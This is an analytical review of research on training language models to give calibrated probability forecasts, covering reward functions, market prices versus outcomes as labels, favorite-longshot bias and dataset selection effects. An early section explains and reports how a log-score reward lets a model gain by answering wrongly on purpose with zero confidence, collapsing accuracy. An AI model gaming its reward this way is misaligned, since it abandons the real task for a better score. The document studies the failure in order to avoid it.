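*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly rewarding only correctness can harm calibration. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the correctness-only reward, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37. Adding a Brier term for the stated confidence, a method they call RLCR, reduced the ECE to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. On six other sets of questions,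 the correctness-only model was worse calibrated than the untrained one, with an ECE of 0.46 against 0.40, and the RLCR model's ECE was 0.21.

If a forecasting model were rewarded only for being on the right side of 50 percent, forecasts of 0.1 and 1 percent would earn the same reward whatever happened. The reward would therefore not stop the model's probability from drifting between them.

Rewarding correctness alongside a calibration score creates a problem that doesn't arise in yes-or-no forecasting. A model that chooses its own answer can give one that is certainly wrong, state zero confidence and get a perfect calibration score. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer with confidence p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average under RLCR. This is at least the zero it would get for a deliberately wrong answer. With a log term in place of the Brier term,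 the average becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p below about 65 percent, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues therefore require a score with a bounded loss.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, observed the failure in practice. They trained a small Qwen model on advanced math problems with several rewards. Accuracy on the easier problems was 53 percent with a correctness-only reward, 51 percent with RLCR's combination, and 0.01 percent with the log term. Training on the log or Brier score without a reward for correctness also brought accuracy close to zero on every dataset.

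None of this counts against the log score for event forecasting, because a model that forecasts a ceasefire cannot improve its score by changing whether the ceasefire happens, at least when the question has already resolved. The problem could return in questions such as "Who will win the election?" if the model names one candidate and is scored only on its confidence in that name.

### Rewards that lean one way

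Tan and colleagues also asked whether a strictly proper reward can push a model towards a particular kind of mistake. Honest reporting maximizes the expected value of such a reward, but the reward may penalize confidence that is slightly too high less than confidence that is too low by the same amount. Imperfect training could then leave the model overconfident.

Researchers trained three small models with a range of rewards that penalized overconfidence to different degrees, without dividing the rewards by their spread. As expected, rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally produced more confident models. On one set of math problems, the correctness-only reward led to the most overconfidence, and the Overconfidence-1000 reward led to slightly less. RLCR's combined reward produced good calibration. The main exception to the trend was one model that often failed to follow the answer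 format.

These results concern confidence in answers, and Tan and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean a probability that is too high. For rare events, it means a probability that is too low. That is the dangerous error when an event has a 1 percent chance of happening, so the rewards they call overconfident are the ones that would protect against it.

For unlikely events, the log score also penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the true probability is 1 percent, a forecast of 0.1 percent raises the expected penalty by 0.0141, while a forecast of 1.9 percent raises it by 0.0026, although both are off by 0.9 points. The Brier score penalizes both equally. If the tendency that Tan and colleagues found carries over to event forecasts, a log-trained model that doesn't reach the best forecast should end up too high on rare events more often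 than too low.

Overconfidence-1000 has a weight function proportional to 1/(1 + 1000c), which puts about a quarter of the total weight between 0.1 and 1 percent, more than the clipped log score does. Forecasting 0.1 percent for a 1 percent event lowers the expected reward by 0.0016, about 20 times as much as under a Brier score scaled to the same range of rewards when the answer is yes. Its loss is bounded, so it would need no floor.

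Nobody has reported training an event forecaster with this reward. It puts about 90 times as much weight at 1 percent as at 99 percent, so its protection against overconfidence depends on how a question is worded. When a government is unlikely to fall this month, the forecast should be near 1 percent if the question is whether it will fall, and near 99 percent if the question is whether it will survive. The reward would guard against overconfidence only on the first question. A trainer would have to phrase every question so that the unlikely outcome is "yes", or use a symmetrical score such as the log score or Beta(0.5,0.5).

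Tan and colleagues' experiments also do not cover the lowest probabilities. Their models chose from 101 confidence levels, the lowest of which meant about 0.5 percent. A forecaster limited to such a scale could not give a probability of 0.1 percent under any reward.

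## Outcomes or market prices as the training target

All five rewards in that comparison scored the model against the actual outcome. A trainer can instead score it against a probability, usually the price of a prediction-market contract that pays one dollar if the event happens. A price of 1 cent becomes a label of 0.01. This is attractive for rare events because an outcome label of 0 provides almost no evidence about whether the chance was 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

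### How much noise a price removes

If an event has a true probability of q, its outcome label has a mean of q and a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). For a 1 percent event, the standard deviation is 0.0995, about ten times the mean. The average of n independent labels for such events has an expected squared error of 0.0099/n. If the market priced these events at 1.5 cents, the squared error of that price would be 0.000025, so a trainer would need about 400 resolved questions of the same kind before the average label became more accurate than the market price.

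Using the market price as the label also makes the reward less variable. If the price is 0.01 and the reward is the negative squared difference between the forecast and the price, a forecast of 0.1 percent earns 0.000081 less than a forecast of 1 percent on every question. With outcome labels, the average difference is the same if 1 percent of the questions resolve yes, but only those questions penalize the lower forecast.

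The drawback of training on prices is that their errors may not average out. If every contract on a 1 percent event trades at 1.5 cents, a model trained on 10,000 of those prices will learn to predict 1.5 percent, while the average of 10,000 independent outcomes would typically be within 0.1 percentage points of the true 1 percent.

Traders may have information that the model lacks, but this is not a problem if the prices are calibrated. For questions that the model cannot distinguish, the best forecast is then their average price, which equals the expected share of those events that happen.

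### Coin flips in place of arithmetic answers

Amit Levy compared the two kinds of label in an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, finished in October 2025. The first test used grade-school arithmetic problems as a stand-in for forecasting questions, because each problem has a known answer. Levy kept problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters in three ways. The first version earned more reward the closer it came to the true answer. For the second, Levy replaced each answer with a random label, so an answer of 30 became 100 with a probability of 30 percent and 0 otherwise. The third was rewarded only for using the right format.

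After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers got about 75% of the problems right. The model trained on coin flips got about 65%, and the one rewarded only for format got about 67.5%. The coin-flip result had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points over several runs. Levy concluded that the noise usually did harm. The gap between true answers and coin flips is four standard deviations, which is convincing, but the gap between coin flips and format alone is only one and could be chance.

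Noise may not have been the main problem. Levy used standard GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards and so pushes answers towards 0 or 100. That would reduce the number of right answers however many examples the model saw. The test also counted an answer of 31 as wrong when the truth was 30, although a forecast that close would be excellent. It included no rare events either. At a probability of 25 percent, the standard deviation of the label is 1.7 times its mean, compared with about ten times at 1 percent.

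### Training on 512 Polymarket prices

For the forecasting test, Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, none of which had resolved, and used their current prices as labels. The models read a short news summary that another AI system had written for each question. With m for the market price and p for the forecast, the reward was the negative cross-entropy:

m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p)

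This is the log score averaged over the two outcomes, with the price as the probability of a yes. It is highest when the forecast equals the price (p = m), but even a perfect match scores below zero, at −0.056 for a price of 1 cent and −0.69 for 50 cents. Levy trained each model size twice, with one pass over the questions, and evaluated the models on the last 128 questions.

| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
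|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.661 ± 0.023 | −0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.975 ± 0.035 | −0.305 ± 0.007 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.995 ± 0.148 | −0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no extra training | −0.62 ± 0.10 | |

All three sizes of Qwen model ended up closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, though Claude was a much stronger general model at the time. The larger Qwen models did no better than the smallest, and Levy suggests that the short summaries limited them all. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did.

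The test measures agreement with market prices, which the Qwen models had just been trained to match and Claude had not. It therefore doesn't show that the Qwen models forecast events better. It is also a weak test of forecasts for rare events, because a model that gave 0.1 percent to every event priced at 1 cent would lose only 0.014 per question, far less than the variation between runs for two of the three model sizes.

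In a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy reports that four of the 512 summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. Even if all four belonged to the 128 evaluation questions, they could change an average score by at most 0.16, less than the gap to Claude. Levy also regrets not choosing evaluation questions from a later period than the training questions.

Dividing by the spread should have done less damage here than in the coin-flip test. When a question's label is a fixed price, the forecast closest to that price always earns the highest reward, with or without the division.

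### When outcome training produced 50 percent for everything

Levy had earlier trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up versions of Wikipedia articles dated no later than the forecast date. They consistently ended up answering 50 percent to every question. For an event with a 1 percent chance, that answer is 50 times too high, which is the opposite of the overconfidence that critics of outcome training fear.

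Levy attributes the 50 percent forecasts to noise in single outcomes, but that explanation seems incomplete. A model that cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones does best by forecasting the base rate, which is 50 percent only if half the questions resolve yes. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards doesn't explain the result either, since it normally drives forecasts to the extremes. But once every rollout forecasts 50 percent, GRPO can no longer move the model.

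The 2026 note says that the failure to remove the division "weakens the outcome-based results in this thesis." Other teams have since trained successfully on outcomes, with more questions, mostly larger models and no division by the spread. Levy's results are a good reason to expect a small model to learn faster from prices, but they do not show that training on outcomes cannot work.

### What a price below 5 cents is worth

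Bettors have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern economists call the favorite–longshot bias. A model trained on prices with this bias would learn to overestimate the probability of rare events.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, measured the bias in 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what buyers would have earned by holding each contract until it resolved. The answer depends heavily on how they averaged the trades:

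| Averaging method | Return on purchases below 5 cents | Return on purchases below 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −17.9% | −19.3% |
| Every question counts equally | −0.5% | −6.3% |
| Every event counts equally | +8.0% | +4.1% |

An "event" here can contain many questions, such as one for each candidate in an election. Buyers lost most in the events with the most money bet on long shots, and returns tended to be worse in events with more questions.

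If these returns for prices below 5 cents also held at exactly 1 cent, events priced at 1 cent would happen between 0.8 and 1.1 percent of the time. All of these errors are small compared with a tenfold error. The middle row is the most relevant for a trainer who takes one price from each question, and its figure of −0.5 percent is indistinguishable from zero.

The average combines very different results across subjects. With every question counted equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 16 percent in politics and 25 percent in weather but gained 2 percent in sports, though the sports gain could be chance. Counting every dollar equally instead turned the weather loss into a 25 percent gain. Because of these differences, a trainer cannot simply reduce all low prices by the same fraction.

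The bias looks much worse on Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected over 300,000 contract prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found that contracts costing 10 cents or less lost buyers more than 60 percent on average, after fees. At that rate, an event priced at 1 cent would happen only about 0.4 percent of the time. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) similarly found in 41.6 million trades that traders bet too much on yes in markets that mostly resolve no.

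### Minimum prices, fees and thin trading

Part of the Kalshi result probably comes from how the exchange quotes prices. All trades in the sample were at whole cents from 1 to 99, so an event with a 0.1 percent chance could not trade below 1 cent. A model trained on that price would learn a probability ten times too high. Many of the prices were also the last before a market closed, when some outcomes were presumably almost settled but a losing contract still cost at least a cent. Polymarket allows lower prices, and one question in Levy's thesis was trading at 0.6 cents.

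Fees alone would leave only small pricing errors uncorrected. During that period, Kalshi charged traders who accepted someone else's offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. At 1 cent, the fee is about 7 percent of the price. Such a trader would gain from buying yes only if the true probability were above 1.07 percent, and from buying no at 99 cents only if it were below 0.93 percent. If the true probability is between those two figures, nobody who pays the fee has a reason to correct the price.

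The low return on correcting a price is a bigger obstacle. If a 1 percent event trades at 2 cents, a trader can buy "no" for 98 cents and expect to gain about 1 cent before fees, which is a poor return if the market takes a year to resolve. But fees and tied-up money cannot be the whole explanation, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long-shot bets lost money even in markets without reported fees, and that the losses were no smaller where the platform let sellers tie up less cash.

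Thin trading is another concern, since the median Kalshi contract attracted only $8,982 in total, counting both sides. But when Bürgi and colleagues sorted contracts into five groups by volume, they found the bias in every group. It was strongest in the least traded fifth and about the same in the other four. Levy's choice of high-volume markets is therefore sensible, but it doesn't eliminate the bias. The bias appeared to weaken in 2025.

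The error in a market price also depends on when the price is taken. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that long shots in markets on daily maximum temperatures were overpriced mainly when the outcome was still distant. In the last 12 hours, the larger error was in the prices of favorites, which were also too high. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that calibration in Kalshi's sports markets also changes as expiry approaches, but not steadily in one direction. A correction fitted to closing prices could therefore be wrong for prices taken a month earlier.

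### Learning from outcomes and people together

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) uses both outcomes and market prices to train a "Beta-Bernoulli calibrator". This language model, with one billion parameters, takes a question and another model's forecast and produces a distribution over plausible probabilities for the event, in the form of a mixture of five beta distributions. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast, and its variance indicates how uncertain the calibrator is about that forecast.

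Outcomes train only the mean of the model's predicted distribution. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60 percent, so they get the same log score whatever happens, although the second is much more spread out. To train the spread as well, the team added a penalty for departing from the distribution of human forecasts. For Metaculus questions, they used individual users' forecasts. Polymarket has no individual forecasts, so they used the range of prices over the life of the market.

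They also trained versions on outcomes alone and on human forecasts alone. This comparison is cleaner than Levy's because the calibrator, the questions and the initial forecasts stay the same. AUC (short for AUC-ROC) measures how well the forecasts rank events.

| Initial forecasts from | Training labels | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outcomes only | 0.127 | 0.030 | 0.729 |
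| Claude Sonnet 4 | Human forecasts only | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.744 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Both, equally weighted | 0.126 | 0.036 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Outcomes only | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.667 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human forecasts only | 0.137 | 0.063 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Both, equally weighted | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.679 |

Human forecasts worked about as well as outcomes as training targets. They seem to have helped the calibrator rank events slightly better, without improving its calibration. The two kinds of label are not fully separate, because Polymarket prices from late in a market already reflect much of what happened. The human label for a rare event that did not happen will therefore often include prices close to zero.

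Training on both outcomes and prices clearly helps when none of the rare events in the training set happened. Suppose 50 questions about events with a 1 percent chance are all priced at 1 cent and all resolve no. The constant forecast that minimizes the loss is zero for outcomes alone, 1 percent for prices alone, and 0.5 percent if the loss adds the two log scores with equal weight. Equal weighting would also halve the error from a biased price. If the price were 2 cents, a model trained on unlimited data would forecast 1.5 percent.

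The calibrator is less precise at the bottom of the scale. The Metaculus data come in 100 bins, so forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 percent fall in the same bin. To avoid extreme predictions, Dai and colleagues also required both parameters of each beta distribution to exceed 1. A single distribution can then have a mean of 0.1 percent only if its second parameter is above 999, which makes it extremely narrow.

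In another test, they deliberately corrupted the human forecasts. Lowering them all by 10 percentage points sometimes improved the results, because 83 percent of the test questions resolved no. This shift would erase every distinction among forecasts below 10 percent, yet the average scores did not reliably get worse.

### Correcting the forecasts after training

Platt scaling is a much simpler correction. It leaves the forecasting model alone and fits two numbers, A and B, to a separate set of resolved questions. In the version that Dai and colleagues tested, a forecast p becomes:

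σ(Ap + B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Isotonic regression, another standard method, adjusts each forecast using a step function that never decreases. The next table compares the methods on forecasts from Qwen3-32B. It also includes the *Future-as-Label* model, which Turtel and colleagues trained from Qwen3-32B.

| Method | Brier score, main test | ECE, main test | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
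|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| *Future-as-Label* model | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |

On questions from the same sources as the training data, a simple correction worked about as well as retraining the model. On 3,208 Kalshi questions, both simple corrections made calibration worse. They had probably been fitted to lower forecasts because most of the original questions resolved no, and so lowered them on Kalshi too, where yes was more common. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator performed better there, possibly because it can take a question's wording into account. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *CHAIN* that calibration errors differ by subject and question type, so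 a single correction cannot suit all forecasts.

This version of Platt scaling barely separates the lowest forecasts. With A = 5 and B = −4, for example, it turns 0.1 percent into 1.81 percent and 1 percent into 1.89 percent. A common alternative applies the formula to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps them apart. Raising 0.1 percent to 1 percent with B = 0 requires a slope of 0.67, which also raises 10 percent to 19 percent. This correction works only if the model is overconfident in the same proportion across the whole range. Otherwise the more numerous forecasts in the middle of the range will mostly determine the slope.

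Isotonic regression can correct the lowest forecasts separately, but the correction then depends on the few of those events that happen. If a model gives 0.1 percent to 50 events whose true probability is 1 percent, most likely none of them happens. Isotonic regression would then lower all 50 forecasts to zero, making the overconfidence worse. The straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to test for bias in Kalshi prices also fails in this range, because using it as a correction would turn a price of 1 cent into a probability of −0.7 percent.

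A correction can do better only by using information from more common events, similar questions or human forecasts. Each of these requires an assumption that can't be tested on the correction set, because it contains too few rare events.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

A model's internal activations may contain a better estimate than its stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of an eight-billion-parameter forecasting model to predict whether its open-ended answers, such as names, would turn out to be right. Expected calibration error was 0.044 for the probe predictions and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence.

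The model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50 percent and too high above it. When the model was 93 percent confident, it was right only 70 percent of the time. One of the other possible answers was therefore correct 30 percent of the time, over four times the 7 percent implied by the model's confidence. The model was too confident that unlikely outcomes, taken as a group, wouldn't happen, but this doesn't show how it would treat a single event with a 1 percent chance.

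The probe gave a better-calibrated number without any change to the model, but it also learned from outcomes. The model was right on more than a third of the questions, so the probe had plenty of examples of both right and wrong answers. A probe for 1 percent events would have only about one yes per hundred questions to learn from, the same shortage that the forecasting model faces.

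## Which questions enter the training set

Rare events that happen are scarce in training data partly because of how trainers collect questions. The collection method affects how often the answer is yes, whether the model ever has to estimate the probability of an unlikely outcome, and how many questions depend on the same few events.

Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the studies by Turtel's group, writes yes-or-no questions from the news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also uses questions written from news articles, but the answers are names or places instead of yes or no. The dataset is called OpenForesight, and the model trained on it is called OpenForecaster. Mantic's questions are all about whether something will happen by a deadline.

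| Training set | Questions | What the model gives | Share that resolved yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning Rod | 7,076, from July 2024 to January 2026 | The chance of a yes | 27.0% |
| OpenForesight | 52,183, from January 2024 to April 2025 | One answer and the chance that it is right | Does not apply |
| Mantic | About 10,000, from August 2024 to December 2025 | A distribution over when the event will happen | Not published; 18.8% in a comparable tournament |

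### Questions written before the outcome

Lightning Rod freezes a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and uses only those articles to generate questions about what might happen next, which keeps hindsight out of the questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions with prediction dates up to the end of January 2025, then tested it on questions from February onwards. The model's Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 questions from the same process and from 0.247 to 0.179 on the 293 Metaculus questions. The trained model also beat a model with seven times as many parameters on both sets. The group later expanded the data to compare five rewards, and the 27.0 percent figure comes from that larger set.

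Mantic generated its questions by a similar process. In the post that Thinking Machines published, the model scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 after it, on a scale where answering 50 percent to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8 percent, the share of questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. That score implies that about 23 percent of the test questions resolved yes.

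Yes rates in this range seem typical of questions that somebody thought worth asking. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them the following January. Of these, 29.1 percent resolved yes, close to the long-run rate of about 30 percent on Metaculus.

The untrained models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts of between 37 and 42 percent, which was 8 to 13 points too high. An average error of that size adds at least 0.006 to 0.016 to the Brier score. For comparison, training with a Brier reward on Lightning Rod's questions improved the score by 0.021. A model could therefore achieve a good part of such a gain just by lowering its forecasts in general, without learning to tell 1 percent risks from 0.1 percent risks.

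A set's yes rate does not determine how many rare events it contains. If half of Lightning Rod's questions concerned events with a 1 percent chance of happening, the other half would need a yes rate of 53 percent to produce the same overall rate. That split is possible but unlikely, given how people and language models choose questions.

### How selection changes the apparent risk

People mostly ask about things that seem possible. A question about a head of government resigning this month usually appears after a scandal or a lost vote, so the resignations people ask about are more likely than resignations in general. Bosse and colleagues list a "non-extreme base rate" among the qualities of a good question. They had planned to discard questions as trivial if their estimated probability was below 2 percent or above 98 percent, but kept them because there were so few.

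Some questions about unlikely events enter the training set through official announcements. The same team noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve no. A model can learn from these questions that bureaucracies are slow, which is useful, but it learns little about coups or bank failures.

Writing questions after the outcome has the opposite effect, because the news reports what happened and seldom what did not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset that Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren generated from news reports. The question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked this in advance, and the answer is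 yes. A model trained on such questions would learn that oddly specific events tend to happen, and would give similar events far too high a probability when the question was written before the outcome.

The pattern is easy to learn. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on the dataset without giving it any news, and it answered over 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, apparently from the wording alone. Lightning Rod's method avoids this problem, though its questions still depend on what the news was covering at the cutoff date.

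Deadlines introduce another bias. A question about whether something will happen by December can resolve yes on any day, but it normally cannot resolve no until December is over. Suppose a trainer has 500 questions with a June deadline and 500 with a December deadline, all opened in January and all with a 1 percent chance of resolving yes. In July, about 5 of the June questions have resolved yes and 495 have resolved no, while two or three of the December questions have resolved yes and none have resolved no. If the trainer collects every resolved question, the yes rate is about 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent, and among the resolved December questions alone it is 100 percent.

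Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions Halawi and colleagues used were of this kind, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In PROPHET, another team's dataset, the figure was at least 10 percent. The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the collection date. In the example, that means dropping all the December questions, including those that have already resolved yes.

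Dropping unclear cases can also shift the yes rate. An event that happened usually leaves a report, but confirming that an obscure event did not happen may require searching official records. If a trainer keeps every "yes" case but discards 30 percent of the "no" cases as uncertain, a 1 percent risk appears to be 1.4 percent. Neither Lightning Rod paper gives the yes rate before and after this step, so the size of the effect in their data is unknown.

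A less cautious resolver makes the opposite mistake by treating a lack of reports as a no. One question from Bosse and colleagues was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Their Gemini agents found no reports of it and wrongly resolved the question as no. When rare events that happened are labeled this way, a model trained on those labels will give rare events too little probability.

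Even random mistakes matter at the bottom of the scale. If a resolver gets a fraction e of both yeses and nos wrong, an event with true probability q appears to happen at the rate:

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5 percent for one automated method. If errors turn yes into no and no into yes at the same rate, an event with a 1 percent chance would be recorded as a yes 2.0 percent of the time at a 1 percent error rate, and 5.9 percent of the time at a 5 percent error rate. When an expert rechecked 100 of the questions from Bosse and colleagues, one yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and two more questions should have had no answer. One false yes is too few to estimate a rate, but if false yeses were about this common, they would outnumber real yeses among the rarest events.

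### Asking only for the best guess

OpenForesight avoids some of these problems by asking open-ended questions, such as who will take over as Ukraine's prime minister by mid-July 2025, instead of yes-or-no questions. Chandak and colleagues started with about 248,000 articles from five news outlets, and a language model wrote up to three questions from each. A second model discarded 60 percent of the questions as invalid and then picked the best remaining one for each article. Over 40 percent of the questions it picked contained their own answer, so the team rewrote or removed them. About 7 percent of the original questions survived. Nearly half of the answers are people's names and a fifth are places.

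The model gives one answer and a probability that it is right. The reward treats every other answer as if the model had given it a probability of zero, which is technically incorrect, according to a footnote in the paper. If the model gives one candidate a 60 percent chance and another candidate wins, its score is the same whether it thought the winner had a 30 percent chance or a 0.1 percent chance. Training therefore gives no direct feedback on how the model judges unlikely answers.

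Low probabilities still come up when a question is so open that even the best guess is probably wrong. The Brier-based reward alone, which is equivalent to RLCR's, gives a 1 percent guess only 0.0001 on average, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for a correct answer, which raised the average reward for a 1 percent guess to 0.0101, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent. The added point does not depend on the stated probability, so it does not change the incentive for calibration.

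The resulting model, OpenForecaster, has eight billion parameters but got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions of the same kind. GPT-OSS-120B was still clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. In a separate experiment with 20,000 training questions, training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on Metaculus, so the final training set also includes 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Much of what OpenForecaster learned about assigning probabilities to stated events probably came from these questions, which make up less than 4 percent of the set.

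A consistency test points to a related weakness. Training made the model more consistent on most checks, but violations rose by 46 percent on the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. A model that fails this check might give a government a 1 percent chance of falling and a 95 percent chance of surviving, which implies a risk of 1 percent by the first answer and 5 percent by the second.

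Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster recipe to GLM-4.5-Air and tested it on questions that require a probability for each answer on a fixed list. After training, the model's top choice was right 42.8 percent of the time, up from 41.6 percent. But its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 (on the doubled scale), and its average log score fell by about 0.12. One would expect this pattern from a model that had practiced giving a probability only to its top choice. But the probabilities may instead have worsened because the model looked up less information. It had trained on articles supplied in advance, and in the test it made only 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the original model. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the same training improved the Brier score from 0.612 to 0.583.

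### Correcting for a different base rate

A model trained where 27 percent of questions resolve yes may later face questions where only 1 percent do. Bayes' rule shows how its forecasts should change. For any piece of evidence:

odds of yes given the evidence = base-rate odds × (chance of the evidence if yes ÷ chance of the evidence if no)

If the ratio in brackets is the same in both settings, only the base-rate odds change, so:

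corrected odds = forecast odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

A forecast of 5 percent has odds of 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. The base-rate odds are 0.27/0.73 = 0.370 in training and 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101 in the new setting. The corrected odds are 0.0526 × 0.0101/0.370 = 0.00144, or a probability of 0.14 percent. The next table applies the same correction to other forecasts.

| Forecast learned at a 27% base rate | Corrected for a 5% base rate | Corrected for a 1% base rate |
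|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.74% | 0.14% |
| 27% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 12% | 2.7% |

Without the correction, the 5 percent forecast would be about 35 times too high. Training on resolved questions can therefore make forecasts of rare events too high as well as too low. This error comes from the mix of questions, so it would remain even with a perfect scoring rule and unlimited training data of the same kind. Conversely, a model trained on questions that resolve yes 1 percent of the time would give forecasts that are far too low on questions that resolve yes 27 percent of the time.

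The correction assumes that the two settings differ only in the share of questions that resolve yes. Among events that happen, the evidence must look the same in both settings, and the same must hold among events that don't happen. Selecting questions by newsworthiness can easily break this assumption. Suppose every training question about a coup concerned a country with serious unrest, because only those countries were in the news, and 5 percent of them had a coup. The model is then used to forecast coups in all countries, where the base rate is 1 percent. For a country with serious unrest, 5 percent is still the right forecast. Unrest didn't help distinguish between the training questions, but it is strong evidence on the full list, so the ratio in brackets has changed. Applying the correction would lower the forecast to 0.14 percent and create the overconfidence that trainers are trying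 to avoid.

A capable model may also adjust for the base rate on its own, since the wording of a question often shows how unusual the event would be. Correcting its forecasts again would then count the same information twice. The formula is therefore most useful when the model cannot detect a new setting from the question or the evidence.

### Eighteen months of questions are one draw of history

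Lightning Rod's 7,076 training questions all come from the same year and a half. Many of the answers depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election and on the new administration's actions on tariffs and the war in Ukraine. Paleka and colleagues use that election as their example of a hidden factor behind many forecasting questions, and point out that a shock such as COVID-19 would affect almost all of them.

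A standard formula shows how much even weak links reduce the information in a dataset. If n questions fall into groups of m, and any two outcomes in a group have correlation ρ, the questions are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the 7,076 questions fell into groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide as much information as about 1,200 independent questions. For 1 percent events, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one event in a group happens, the chance of any other rises to about 11 percent, which is plausible for the effects of a war or a financial crisis.

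When one shock affects the whole period, adding questions from that period does not help. Suppose an unpredictable financial crisis has a 5 percent chance of occurring during the training period. Large banks fail in 0.5 percent of the relevant questions without a crisis and in 10.5 percent with one, so the true probability of a failure is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10.5, or 1 percent. Even with a million questions from this period, a model has a 95 percent chance of learning 0.5 percent, which is half the true risk, and a 5 percent chance of learning 10.5 percent, which is about ten times the true risk. The estimates would average 1 percent over many possible histories, but a trainer has data from only one.

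Trainers cannot easily use older crises as questions, because the model's original training data already includes the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues show that the time between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release has been shrinking. The original training data also covers earlier wars and bank failures, so the model starts with information from well beyond the 18 months. But fine-tuning on a calm period could teach it to give that information less weight.

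Testing is also harder to interpret when the training and test questions cover the same period. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The model had not seen the test questions, but it may have learned from other questions how 2025 turned out. The models it was compared with had knowledge cutoffs before the tournament began. Some of the seven-point gain could therefore come from hindsight, and the post does not describe a check for this. *Future-as-Label* avoids the problem by testing only on predictions made after the training period.

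Repeated forecasts of one event are an extreme case of dependence. The 3,965 forecasting tasks that Ye and colleagues used came from only 1,028 events. If every event had a 1 percent chance of happening and the evidence never changed, the share of tasks resolving yes would typically differ from 1 percent by 0.31 percentage points, the same error as with 1,028 separate questions. Treating the tasks as independent would put that error at 0.16 points. The team accounted for this dependence in its confidence intervals by resampling whole events instead of individual forecasts.

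Training on multiple dates per event still improved the Brier score compared with training on one, by 0.072 on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 on those made in the last three days. The model seems to learn from the additional dates how to forecast with less evidence and more time remaining, but those dates cannot add a rare event that did not happen.

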